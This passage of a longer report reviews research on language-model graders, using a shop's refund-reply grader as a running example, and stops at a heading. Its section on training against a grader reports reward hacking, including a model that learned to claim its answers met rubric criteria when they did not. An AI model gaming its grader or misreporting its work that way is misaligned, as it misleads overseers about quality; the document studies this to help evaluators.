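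Only one set had three positive examples, and it also had a different mix of question types, so the ratio may not explain the whole jump. None of the four-example prompts in this comparison used only positive examples. In separate runs with a single example, the grader's acceptance rate was about 5 points higher on one dataset and 7 on the other when that example was positive. The refund shop therefore has reason to include both kinds of example and to be wary of a pass rate that looks right. With the first balanced set, the grader came within a point of the human acceptance rate but misjudged 82 of 200 answers, because its false passes and false fails cancelled out.

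The choice of examples also affects the results. With a single example in the prompt, the video model's measured accuracy ranged from 53% to 71% depending on which example was used. The video model saw the example too, so the grader isn't responsible for all of that variation. Ahmad and colleagues kept the order of the examples fixed. They cite work from 2022 in which order alone changed accuracy by up to 30 points, but that work tested older models on classification tasks.

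Adding more examples soon stops helping. *AltRA-Test* (2026) varied the number of examples from zero to fifteen on five datasets, and going beyond five changed only four results. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) supplied one example per label and found almost no gain in most cases.

Examples seem to help most when they come from the same task as the output being graded. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two raters put all outputs in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. For essays, they added context and three scored essays on the same topic. This raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on word choice from 0.45 to 0.55, but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's from 0.55 to 0.51. For checking whether a model had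 followed instructions, the examples came from different instructions and made almost no difference to GPT-4o's agreement with people.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) used even closer examples, human annotations of other responses to the same scenario. As the prompt included more of them, the graders' average kappa on privacy leaks rose from 0.45 to 0.59. The test had only 60 responses, but the result is consistent with the essay result. For a draft about a day-45 return, the shop should probably show the grader labelled day-45 drafts.

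### Scales and separate judgments

A grader can give a different relative score when only the scale changes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Agreement between the average human and average model scores was best on the 0-to-5 scale and worst on the 0-to-10 scale, though the best scale varied by benchmark. Graders could give fractional scores on every scale, so the better agreement on the 0-to-5 scale wasn't due to fewer possible scores.

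Huynh and colleagues tested yes-or-no verdicts on instruction following, and their result goes against the usual advice to use checkable criteria. GPT-4o's agreement with people, measured by τ, was 0.54 for a single score from 1 to 5, 0.46 for yes-or-no criteria judged separately and 0.17 for the same criteria judged together. Part of the gap between the first two may come from the measure. If people answer only yes or no while the grader gives graded probabilities, τ can't exceed about 0.71 even when the grader is perfect. The experiment also changed the scale and split up the rubric at the same time, so we can't tell from it which scale is better.

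The drop from 0.46 to 0.17 is more informative, because only the grouping changed. When GPT-4o and Llama answered all the criteria in one call, they leaned heavily towards yes. *RubricEval* (2026) also found that judging one criterion per call was more accurate than judging a whole checklist at once, but cost more. In Huynh and colleagues' study, separate calls also did better in most of the essay comparisons, although GPT-4o did better on several essay criteria when it judged them together.

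One possible reason is the halo effect, in which a first impression influences scores on later criteria. People show this effect too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, found no credible evidence that models show it more than trained humans do, but leaves the question open because its measure of the effect depends heavily on how researchers calibrate it.

Researchers have also tested splitting a judgment into parts. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *HD-Eval*, broke a task into finer and finer criteria, weighted them to match human preferences and dropped those that made little difference. They reported better agreement with human judgments in three domains. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that fine-grained judging of research agents consistently detected more failures than an overall judgment.

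Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, shows that the benefit depends on what the grader splits. Graders compared a candidate answer with a reference and decided whether the reference fully supported it. In one design, the grader split the candidate into claims and looked for each in the reference. In another, it split the reference and looked for each claim in the candidate. A third applied an ordinary rubric without splitting anything. On ASQA, a set of questions with several correct answers, half the candidates were complete and half left out some of the answers:

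| Grader | Splits the candidate | No splitting | Splits the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

A grader that checks each claim in an incomplete answer can mark every claim correct and fail to detect what is missing. But on TruthfulQA, where the bad candidate answers contained popular misconceptions, splitting a candidate into claims worked at least as well as grading it whole.

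The ASQA figures overstate how well splitting the reference works, because the complete candidates were exact copies of the reference. On model-written answers, splitting the reference flagged most of the supposedly complete ones as incomplete. When Zhang labelled 60 answers by a looser standard, splitting the candidate did slightly better than not splitting. The shop would split the draft to catch false promises, and would split the policy to catch missing conditions only if it wants every condition in every draft.

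### Asking several graders

If graders made independent mistakes, a majority vote of many would almost always be right. The loss from shared mistakes is

effective number of graders = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of graders and ρ the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a ρ of 0.39 for nine models from seven families, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent graders. However many similar models joined, the number could not pass 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

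The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels per item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli chose the best member using the same data, which favours that member, but a team with labels can choose in nearly the same way. When all nine members agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of items.

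Newer models are more accurate but no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The models averaged 92% accuracy, and their majority vote reached 93%. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent graders. On 300 pairs about safety, the majority vote reached 68%, below the models' average accuracy of 71%. Using models from different companies didn't help much, since errors correlated at 0.42 across providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

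Adding more independent votes helps little if they are often wrong. Adding five weak open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, less often than GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Treating every vote as separate evidence also makes differences look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs from one category of RewardBench and compared two significance tests, one that counted all 1,000 votes from ten graders and one that correctly counted each pair once. In 28% of the draws, only the first test found a significant difference.

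### Order, length and tone

When a grader compares two answers, researchers can swap the order of the answers and see whether the grader still picks the same one. Norman and colleagues did this with 21 models and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from half. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in five language models from 2026 but did find it in eight of the cheaper decision models.

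Position bias remains a problem. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 cases, compared with 68 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second answer in that study, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first on 21 of 29 questions. So even the direction of the bias can change with the task and the prompt.

The usual remedy for position bias is to grade each pair in both orders and call it a tie if the verdicts conflict. This removes the bias but can discard a lot of information. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), a study of older open models, 55% of pairs got a different winner after the swap. Position bias matters when the shop compares two versions of its assistant, but not when a grader marks one refund draft at a time.

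Length is harder to isolate because a longer answer may be better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used two kinds of pairs. In one, a model had padded an answer without adding facts, and in the other, the shorter answer was a truncated copy that had lost content. A grader that judges only content should reject the truncated copy and give no credit for padding. Three of the five graders clearly preferred the padded answers, while Claude slightly preferred the originals. All four judged most truncated answers to be worse. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found a length bias in all five of its 2026 language models, so this bias has persisted longer than position bias.

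Some graders favour short answers instead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics. One based on Llama picked the correct solution 81% of the time when it was the shorter one and 56% when it was the longer one. A correction raised accuracy on long correct solutions to 76% and left accuracy on short ones almost unchanged. The same correction lowered the accuracy of an older model, DeBERTa, on long correct solutions from 84% to 47%, about the level of guessing, probably because the model had relied mostly on length.

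Another remedy is to adjust the results afterwards. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates how much length contributed to a model's wins and removes that contribution. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), this brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to Chatbot Arena's. The adjustment could take away credit for useful detail, so a shop would do better to check whether the extra sentences contain anything a customer needs.

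Evidence on confident style is less direct. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that emotional tone and appeals to authority still change the verdicts of 2026 models. For tone, 90% of the variation between cases came from the prompt, so some rewrites changed almost every grader's verdict and others changed almost none. A panel of graders would offer little protection against rewrites that affect nearly all of them.

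### Self-preference

A model that prefers its own answers may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates these two explanations by comparing the model's scores with independent judgments of quality. But this comparison doesn't rule out a third explanation, which is that on questions the model got wrong, it may pick its own answer because it can't tell which answer is right.

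Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by taking cases where the grader's own answer was worse than a competitor's and replacing the grader's answer with an equally bad one from another model. If the grader votes for the substitute just as often, authorship can't be the cause. On a reading test, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30%, and gave the substitutes 6.5 points more. Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35%, and gave the substitutes only 6.5 points less.

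Across repeats of four earlier studies, this comparison accounted for 90% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On AlpacaEval, the remaining preference was about zero for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, 5 points for the 7B model and 12 points for the 32B model, so stronger graders may not be safer. The method could understate the bias if a substitute came from a closely related model that writes in the same style.

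*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) supports the sceptical view of self-preference. Kimi K2.6 seemed to favour itself most, but nearly all the other graders rated its choices highly too. After the researchers excluded two graders that barely distinguished good from bad, no positive self-preference remained.

Family resemblance is a related problem. Awuni and colleagues had models from four families judge one another's answers, with each pair shown in both orders. The obvious measure, how much a grader supports its own family compared with others, made Qwen look very biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. They instead held the family of the answer fixed and compared graders:

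| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own family's grader | Average support from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every model family got extra support from its own grader, averaging 6.7 points. Controlling for human labels on 248 pairs did not reduce the effect. Familiar wording may explain much of it, because text from a grader's own family was about twice as predictable to it per word. Awuni and colleagues cite *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as evidence that models also favour their own family when they grade against a rubric.

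The natural remedy is to use a grader from a model family that wrote neither answer. That removes this advantage, but the panel studies show that such a grader may still share the other models' mistakes.

### Training a model against a grader

So far the outputs didn't respond to the grader. In reinforcement learning they do, because the grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the score as a sum:

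score = true quality + bias + noise

When the highest-scoring of many drafts is chosen, and the grader has no bias, half of the winner's lead in score reflects higher quality on average, provided that quality and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing from more drafts therefore still raises quality, at half the rate it raises the score. Quality falls only if selection favours something that raises the score but makes the answer worse, and the bias term represents this effect.

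Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this pattern in 2022. When they trained a model against a learned reward model, its score on a separate "gold" reward model, which stood in for people, eventually started to fall. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises that result and lists newer studies in which rubrics have the same weakness.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. They trained it with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers for comparison but did not influence training.

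With the weak grader, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak grader had just begun to mark as met early in training, and 65% later. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger grader kept improving.

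Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria. That rate covers all criteria rather than just the newly credited ones, but it was a poor guide to how unreliable the new credits would be. Training selects for answers that score well, so it turns up the grader's errors more often than random sampling does.

The weak grader tended to accept answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or covered the right topic but not the specific claim. The stronger grader made these kinds of mistakes about one seventh as often.

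A better grader can't make up for a rubric that omits something important. Even with the stronger grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger effect in medical consultations, where rubric coverage rose by 5 points while appropriateness, which the training score left out, fell by 28. Without a rubric, one grader preferred the untrained model in about two thirds of pairs and another in nearly all of them.

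Models can also learn to say that they have met the criteria. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in training increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the required explanation was missing. When the researchers regraded such answers with a grader that had to quote supporting text for each criterion, the scores fell. This directly supports Nowicki and Bhat's advice to require evidence. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead proposes leaving out random criteria at each training step so that the model never optimises the same rubric twice.

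These studies show less about human opinion than their titles suggest, because the judges of true quality were mostly other models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel members with human graders and found macro-F1 scores of about 0.80, similar to agreement between people. Still, a panel that overlooks the same flaws as the training grader would miss some of the decline in quality. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same model family as the training grader recorded a smaller decline than the other judges did.

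### What carries over to a grader in use

The size and direction of most biases depend on the model version. A team that switches its grader's model should rerun simple tests, such as swapping the order of two answers or padding a draft without adding facts. Grading the same output several times is also worthwhile, because *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that graders differed roughly 40-fold in how stable their verdicts were. Results about the best scale or number of examples also transfer poorly to a new model or task.

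Shared errors are more likely to persist, because they appear in both the older panel and the newest one. The danger of optimising against a grader should persist too, because it requires only a grader with systematic mistakes and some search for high scores, with or without training. If the shop's developers keep rewriting the assistant's prompt until the grader's score goes up, they are optimising against the grader by hand. Error rates measured on the old drafts may then be too low, so staff should label a fresh sample of drafts from the final prompt before anyone relies on its score.

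## Studies of the people who set the criteria and supply domain rules

Staff who label a fresh sample of drafts may not apply the standard they began with. Shankar and colleagues saw people testing EvalGen, a tool that chooses checks to match a user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, change their criteria during the test. They called this "criteria drift."

### Criteria drift

All nine participants in the EvalGen study had experience building products on language models. Each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. They had to build a set of automated checks for the outputs of a task the researchers supplied. In this task, GPT-3.5-Turbo picked out up to three well-known entities, such as companies or celebrities, from each of 100 tweets and described each entity in a sentence. The prompt included an instruction not to extract hashtags.

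Six of the nine participants immediately asked EvalGen to suggest criteria, one wrote a criterion first, and two graded five to ten outputs before seeing any suggestions. All nine then edited the list of criteria and graded more outputs, and the grading often made them want to change the list again. Five wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, both wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns.

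Some participants also went back and changed earlier grades. One instead gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

A rubric that someone finishes before reading any outputs will therefore probably lack some criteria, and labels made before the rubric changes can become outdated. Suppose the shop's staff have labelled 500 drafts and accepted 200 when they notice that some replies promise a refund without explaining how to return the goods. They decide to require an explanation, which 20 of the 200 accepted drafts lack. They then label another 500 drafts under the new rule and accept 180. If nobody relabels the first batch, a perfect grader will fail 20 of the 380 drafts marked acceptable, and its measured sensitivity will be about 95%.

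Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle criteria before judging outputs. A study of nine people working for less than an hour on an unfamiliar task can't prove that, and someone who has handled refunds for ten years would presumably start with firmer views. But they doubt that more time would have stopped the participants' criteria from drifting, because the participants were adapting them to whatever the model produced.

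Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, interviewed eight practitioners who were trying out a similar tool, EvaluLLM. They call the participants domain experts, but the participants' expertise was in evaluating models, and the task was to find the best model for writing news headlines. Participants had to give criteria before seeing any headlines, and one struggled because of this. Another said it was hard to work out, even in their own mind, what makes a title good. Participants wanted several rounds to refine their criteria and tended to start with accuracy and consider style later.

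Criteria can also change without anyone reading new outputs. Pan and colleagues heard that teams care mostly about feasibility at the start of a project, and later about monitoring and user feedback. A shop testing whether its assistant can read the policy at all may ignore tone, but it will need a criterion for tone before customers see the replies.

### What domain experts add, before and after reading outputs

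Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence about domain experts in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users to write criteria for answers to requests in nutrition or algebra. For each of three requests, participants wrote criteria from the request alone, then read three model answers and revised or extended their list. Five language models did the same.

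The dietitians added knowledge that wasn't in the request. One required any recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. After reading answers about weight loss, another ruled out the paleo diet, which one answer had recommended. The models' criteria mostly restated the request. After reading the answers, the models wrote criteria about what the answers already contained and didn't address errors or gaps. One model's criterion required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out.

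The table gives the average number of nutrition criteria per person or model on three subjects, written before and after reading the answers:

| Subject of the criteria | Dietitians | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of diets | 1.2 before, 2.0 after | none | 1.2 before, 0.2 after |
| Follow-up questions to the client | 2.6 before, 0.6 after | 0 before, 0.4 after | none |
| Whether the answer is understandable | 0 before, 4.2 after | 0.6 before, 1.8 after | 1.2 before, 0.4 after |

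Dietitians wanted the assistant to ask about things like the client's dietary history, which no model suggested. But they wrote about whether the answers were understandable only after they had some to read.

The models were from 2024 and were given a minimal prompt, so current models with better instructions might do better. The researchers also invited everyone to revise their lists, which probably encouraged changes. They didn't test whether any group's criteria made a grader more accurate.

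Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of the change was real drift and how much was overfitting to the three answers. I think the EvalGen participants who relaxed their rule on proper nouns were closer to overfitting, because they lowered the standard after seeing how often the model failed to meet it.

 

It makes sense for the shop to add a criterion when a draft exposes a gap, but not to drop "counted from delivery" just because the assistant keeps getting it wrong. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs and come back later to look for errors and omissions. Recording the reason for each change and trying the revised criterion on outputs from a different model would also help.

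### What specialists notice and graders miss

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared a model grader with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. In each field, the specialists read 25 questions, each with one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5-turbo, and chose the better answer. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, once with an ordinary prompt and once with instructions to act as an expert in the field. Ten lay people per field also voted. Guessing would give 50% agreement:

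| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Grader with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| Grader told to act as an expert, with specialists | 68% | 64% |
| Specialists with each other | 75% | 72% |
| Grader with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| Grader told to act as an expert, with lay people | 76% | 76% |

Every figure for the grader is a multiple of 4%, so each is apparently a share of the 25 questions. If so, telling the grader to act as an expert changed the result on just one question per field, which is too small a difference to recommend the instruction.

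The gap between specialists and lay people matters more, because a clinic that checked this grader only against lay votes would have found 80% agreement and might have trusted it with clinical advice.

The grader often missed problems that the specialists described in their written reasons. One dietitian objected that an answer failed to stress the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. A psychologist called another answer harmful because it told the reader what condition they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms. The grader's explanations tended to repeat details from the answers. It also treated more detailed answers as clearer, while a psychologist praised a short answer because too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

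GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably catch more of the factual mistakes. It may not be better at judging how much a worried client should read, because that depends on experience with clients, and the specialists themselves disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs.

### The argument for feedback from outside

A grader's verdict can draw on the output, the rubric, what its tools return and what the model learned in training. A rule that appears in none of these can't affect the verdict. For example, two shops might use the same assistant, rubric, tools and grader, but only one accepts late returns of Christmas gifts, and neither has written down its rule. The grader is then as likely to pass a draft offering a refund for a late gift in one shop as in the other. If that probability is 70%, the grader is right about such drafts 70% of the time in the shop that accepts late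 returns and 30% of the time in the other.

More readings don't help, because a majority vote over a hundred independent readings would move the first shop towards 100% and the second towards zero, leaving the average at 50%. Another reading is useful only when the grader had the rule and overlooked it.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) supports this with an experiment. Without seeing any human labels, a model split the rubrics from three datasets into 75 smaller criteria and clarified some of the wording. Model graders then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with people did not increase. A team that measured only the agreement between its graders would have thought the rubric had improved.

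A good reply to this argument is that much of the information is already written down. A grader that can open the shop's policy page doesn't need a person to supply the policy. Similarly, an expert's reference answer helped graders with finance questions they couldn't answer themselves. Models can also draft rubrics. Eight of the nine participants in the EvalGen study were pleasantly surprised by the criteria the tool suggested, and one said it helped with writer's block.

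In *Rubricon* (2026), a model drafts five rubrics for a task and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then writes answers designed to satisfy that rubric, looks for defects in them and turns the defects into new criteria. *RubricCraft* (2026) compares several attempts at the same task and uses the differences between them in place of a user's grades. This automates part of what EvalGen's participants did when they read outputs and noticed something new.

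Comparing attempts reveals a missing criterion only if the attempts differ on it. For example, if every refund draft counts the 30 days from purchase, comparing the drafts won't expose the mistake. A strong model is also no more likely than a weak one to know about an unwritten gift exception.

Drafted rubrics also need checking. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), having a model expand human-written criteria reduced agreement with people by 15–20%, while adding short, concrete examples improved it.

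### Four refund cases

If the shop extended its refund period from 30 to 45 days last week, a grader whose rubric still gives 30 days will fail correct drafts. Retrieval solves this problem if somebody has published the new policy with its starting date and the grader opens the current version.

An unwritten exception is harder for a grader to handle. Suppose staff accept returns of Christmas gifts until 31 January, whatever the delivery date. The policy page gives a clear but wrong answer. If the grader can search old replies, it may find a dozen refunds for late gifts, but these don't show whether staff were following a rule or making a mistake. The search does produce a precise question that a member of staff could answer in a minute.

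People also read some clauses differently. For example, an order might arrive in two parcels a week apart, under a policy that allows 30 days "from delivery". The head of customer service counts from the last parcel, while her deputy counts each item from the day it came. Both have read the policy, so retrieving it again won't help. A model can point out the ambiguity and list the possible readings, but the shop has to choose one unless the law already decides the matter.

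The last case is deciding how much risk to accept. A stricter gate lets fewer false promises reach customers but leaves more requests waiting for staff. A model can estimate both numbers, but whoever is accountable for the losses should decide. One EvalGen participant wanted a separate limit on false failures for each criterion, because some failures are tolerable and some criteria "must absolutely pass".

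Retrieval therefore fully settles only the changed policy, and drafting a rubric settles none of the four by itself. Much of the work can still be automated, because people have to supply each missing rule or decision only once, and the grader can then apply it to thousands of drafts.

### From one correction to a rule and a test

Experts have little time for this work. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise university teachers. The teaching experts grew tired of repetitive tasks, and those who knew little about AI found it hard to design evaluation criteria. Developers partly made up for this by using their own judgment. The team used disagreements between the experts and the model grader to improve the rubric's wording and scales and to add context.

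Correcting a particular verdict is easier than writing a rubric from scratch, so a team should learn as much as it can from each correction. Suppose the shop's grader fails a draft that offers a refund for a gift on day 39, and a staff member says the draft is fine. Someone should ask why, and where the exception ends. The answer becomes the rule "Customers may return gifts bought between 1 November and 24 December until 31 January." The shop should record who confirmed the rule, when, and whether it applies next year.

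The correction also gives the shop a labelled pair that differs in one fact:

| Request | Draft | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A gift bought on 10 December and delivered on 12 December; the customer writes on 20 January | Offers a full refund | Positive example |
| The same dates, but the customer bought it for herself | Offers a full refund | Negative example |

Another pair could test the deadline, with one customer writing on 31 January and the other on 1 February. A grader that learned only to grade more leniently in January would fail these tests.

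The shop then adds both pairs to a regression test, a collection of old cases that it reruns whenever it changes the rubric, the prompt or the grader's model. Staff also need to search the existing labels for late gifts and correct any that the rule has made out of date. Drafts used to write the rule can't go into the calibration set.

Changing the rubric alone may not change the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations and left the answers unchanged. The grader's verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases with answers from Gemma and 32.2% with answers from LLaMA. The paper counts every unchanged verdict as an error, but some can be correct, since an answer that never mentions a doctor fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". Even so, the shop shouldn't assume that replacing "30" with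 "45" in a prompt will make the grader pass a refund on day 40.

*Evalet* (2025) shows how to test such a fix. Participants corrected faults in a grader by rewording criteria and adding examples. For each task, the researchers had picked two common faults and five outputs that showed each one. They ran the corrected grader three times on each output, for 30 verdicts per task, and counted how many were right. This measures whether the fix works on new cases of the same fault. The shop should also test drafts whose verdicts ought to stay the same, because a fix for gifts could easily make the grader accept other late returns.

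### When experts disagree

Two participants in the EvalGen study wanted a criterion about hashtags. For "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out, and the other wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen generated the same code for both, which searched for the hash character. This check matched the second participant's grades but not the first's, and no amount of grading would have produced one that suited both.

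When experts disagree, each should write down a reason before they discuss the case. If one of them missed a date or an attachment, pointing it out may end the disagreement. If both have the same facts, the person with authority over the rule should decide. For the two parcels, that is the owner of the refund policy, and her decision should go into both the policy and the rubric.

A majority vote is a reasonable way to reduce careless errors when the question has a right answer. It works poorly for settling what the shop's policy is, because three new employees could outvote the only person who knows about the gift exception.

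Who should decide also depends on the criterion. Customers can judge better than the head of customer service whether a reply is understandable, and the lay users in the criteria study concentrated on layout and plain language. Developers can decide whether a check is practical, but they shouldn't settle a refund rule just because the expert is busy. Shankar and colleagues suggest a process like a pull request, in which coworkers review a proposed check before it takes effect. That would at least show when a developer has changed a domain rule.

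Some disagreements between experts don't need to be resolved. If two experts prefer different greetings and both are harmless, the rubric can allow either. Participants in the criteria study sometimes left a criterion broad on purpose, to mark a point for discussion. A grader can send such cases to a person, and any claim about its accuracy on clear cases should exclude them.

### Sampling passed outputs

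Staff look at the drafts the grader fails, because those wait in a queue. Someone also has to read a sample of the drafts that passed to find false passes.

The sample of passed drafts should be at least partly random. In the refund error table, 180 of the 540 passed drafts are unacceptable, so a random 50 would contain about 17 unacceptable ones. With a much better grader, a small sample may contain none. If 3% of passed drafts are unacceptable, a random sample of 100 will still contain none of them about one time in twenty, so finding none in 100 is decent evidence only that the rate is below roughly 3%.

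Random sampling finds rare faults slowly, so the shop should also select drafts that are more likely to be wrong. These might include drafts for requests close to the deadline, drafts on which two graders disagree, and drafts affected by a recent policy change. The results then need to be weighted by group size. Suppose 60 of the 540 passed drafts concern requests near the deadline. Staff read a random 30 of these and find 20 bad ones, then read a random 48 of the other 480 and find 14. Without weighting, 34 of the 78 sampled drafts are bad, or 44%. The weighted estimate is 60 × 20/30 + 480 × 14/48 = 180 bad drafts, or 33% of those that passed.

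Reviewers should know the current policy and give their label before they see the grader's verdict or reasoning. The form should also include a question about problems the rubric doesn't mention.

Each round should include a few drafts that staff have labelled before. If the new labels differ, the shop can ask whether the policy changed, the first label was a mistake or the staff's standards have changed.

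## Reports from quality gates in use

A team can learn how often its grader is wrong by reviewing a sample of drafts. The consequences of those errors depend on where the team places the gate. The gate can go before a software change ships, before an output reaches a user, or inside an agent's revision loop, where a failed draft goes back to the agent.

| Gate | Cost of a false pass | Cost of a false fail |
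|---|---|---|
| Before a software change ships | Every customer gets the worse version until someone notices | Developers look for a fault that isn't there, and may learn to ignore the gate |
| Before an output reaches a user | One customer gets a bad reply | One customer waits for a person to reply |
| Inside a revision loop | The loop ends with the bad version in place | The agent does another round of work and may spoil a good draft |

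### Setting the threshold

Some graders give the probability that an output is acceptable instead of a plain pass or fail. The cheapest policy is then to release an output when

probability > cost of a false pass / (cost of a false pass + cost of a false fail)

If a false promise costs the shop 19 times as much as a needless delay, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. This works only if about 95% of the drafts that the grader scores as 95% likely to be acceptable are acceptable.

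A pass-or-fail grader leaves the shop less choice. The refund grader passes 360 acceptable drafts and 180 unacceptable ones, so releasing them makes sense only if a false pass does less than twice as much harm as a false fail. If false promises do more harm than that, the shop should have staff read every draft until it has a better grader.

In a revision loop, an overly strict grader does less harm than a lenient one. Nowicki and Bhat point out that the strict grader adds an extra round, while the lenient one ends the loop too early. But extra rounds don't always improve the work. An engineer at Anthropic built a loop in which one agent designed web pages and another graded them. The loop usually ran for 5 to 15 rounds, and the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. A team that uses such a loop should therefore keep the earlier versions.

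### Regression and capability suites

A gate on a software change usually depends on a suite of test tasks. Anthropic distinguishes regression suites, which contain tasks the agent already handles, from capability suites, which contain tasks it struggles with. An agent should pass nearly 100% of a regression suite, so any drop suggests something has broken. A capability suite should start with a low pass rate, because its purpose is to show developers what to improve.

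A high pass rate also makes damage easier to detect. If the shop has 100 regression tasks and the assistant passes each one 99% of the time, it will fail four or more in only about 2% of runs, so a change that completely breaks five tasks will be easy to notice. If the assistant passed each task only half the time, its score would often vary by five tasks or more by chance, and the same damage could go unnoticed.

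Requiring a perfect score would be too strict, because even an undamaged assistant would pass all 100 tasks in only 37% of runs. The shop could block a change after four failures and rerun the failed tasks to see which fail every time. A few tasks, such as not revealing another customer's address, are important enough that one confirmed failure should block the change.

Repeated trials also show how consistent an agent is. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed at least once in three trials 98% of the time, but in all three only 42% of the time. Anthropic calls the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k, where k is the number of trials, and says pass^k matters especially for agents that deal with customers. Pass^k would suit the shop's regression suite better, because a customer gets only one reply.

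Once an agent reliably passes a capability task, the task can move to the regression suite. The capability suite then needs harder tasks, or it will stop showing improvement. Qodo, which makes code-review tools, was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests used single attempts at coding problems and did not capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built new tests for those tasks.

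Descript, whose agent edits videos, runs separate test suites for quality and regressions. According to Anthropic, it moved from manual grading to model graders, with criteria from its product team and periodic checks against human judgments. Bolt, whose agent builds apps, added tests only after the agent was widely used. In three months, it built a system that analyses the code, tests the apps in a browser with other agents, and uses model graders for qualities such as following instructions. These accounts are useful as examples of design, but Anthropic doesn't give error rates for either company's graders, so they don't show how well the systems work.

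### How Outcomes works

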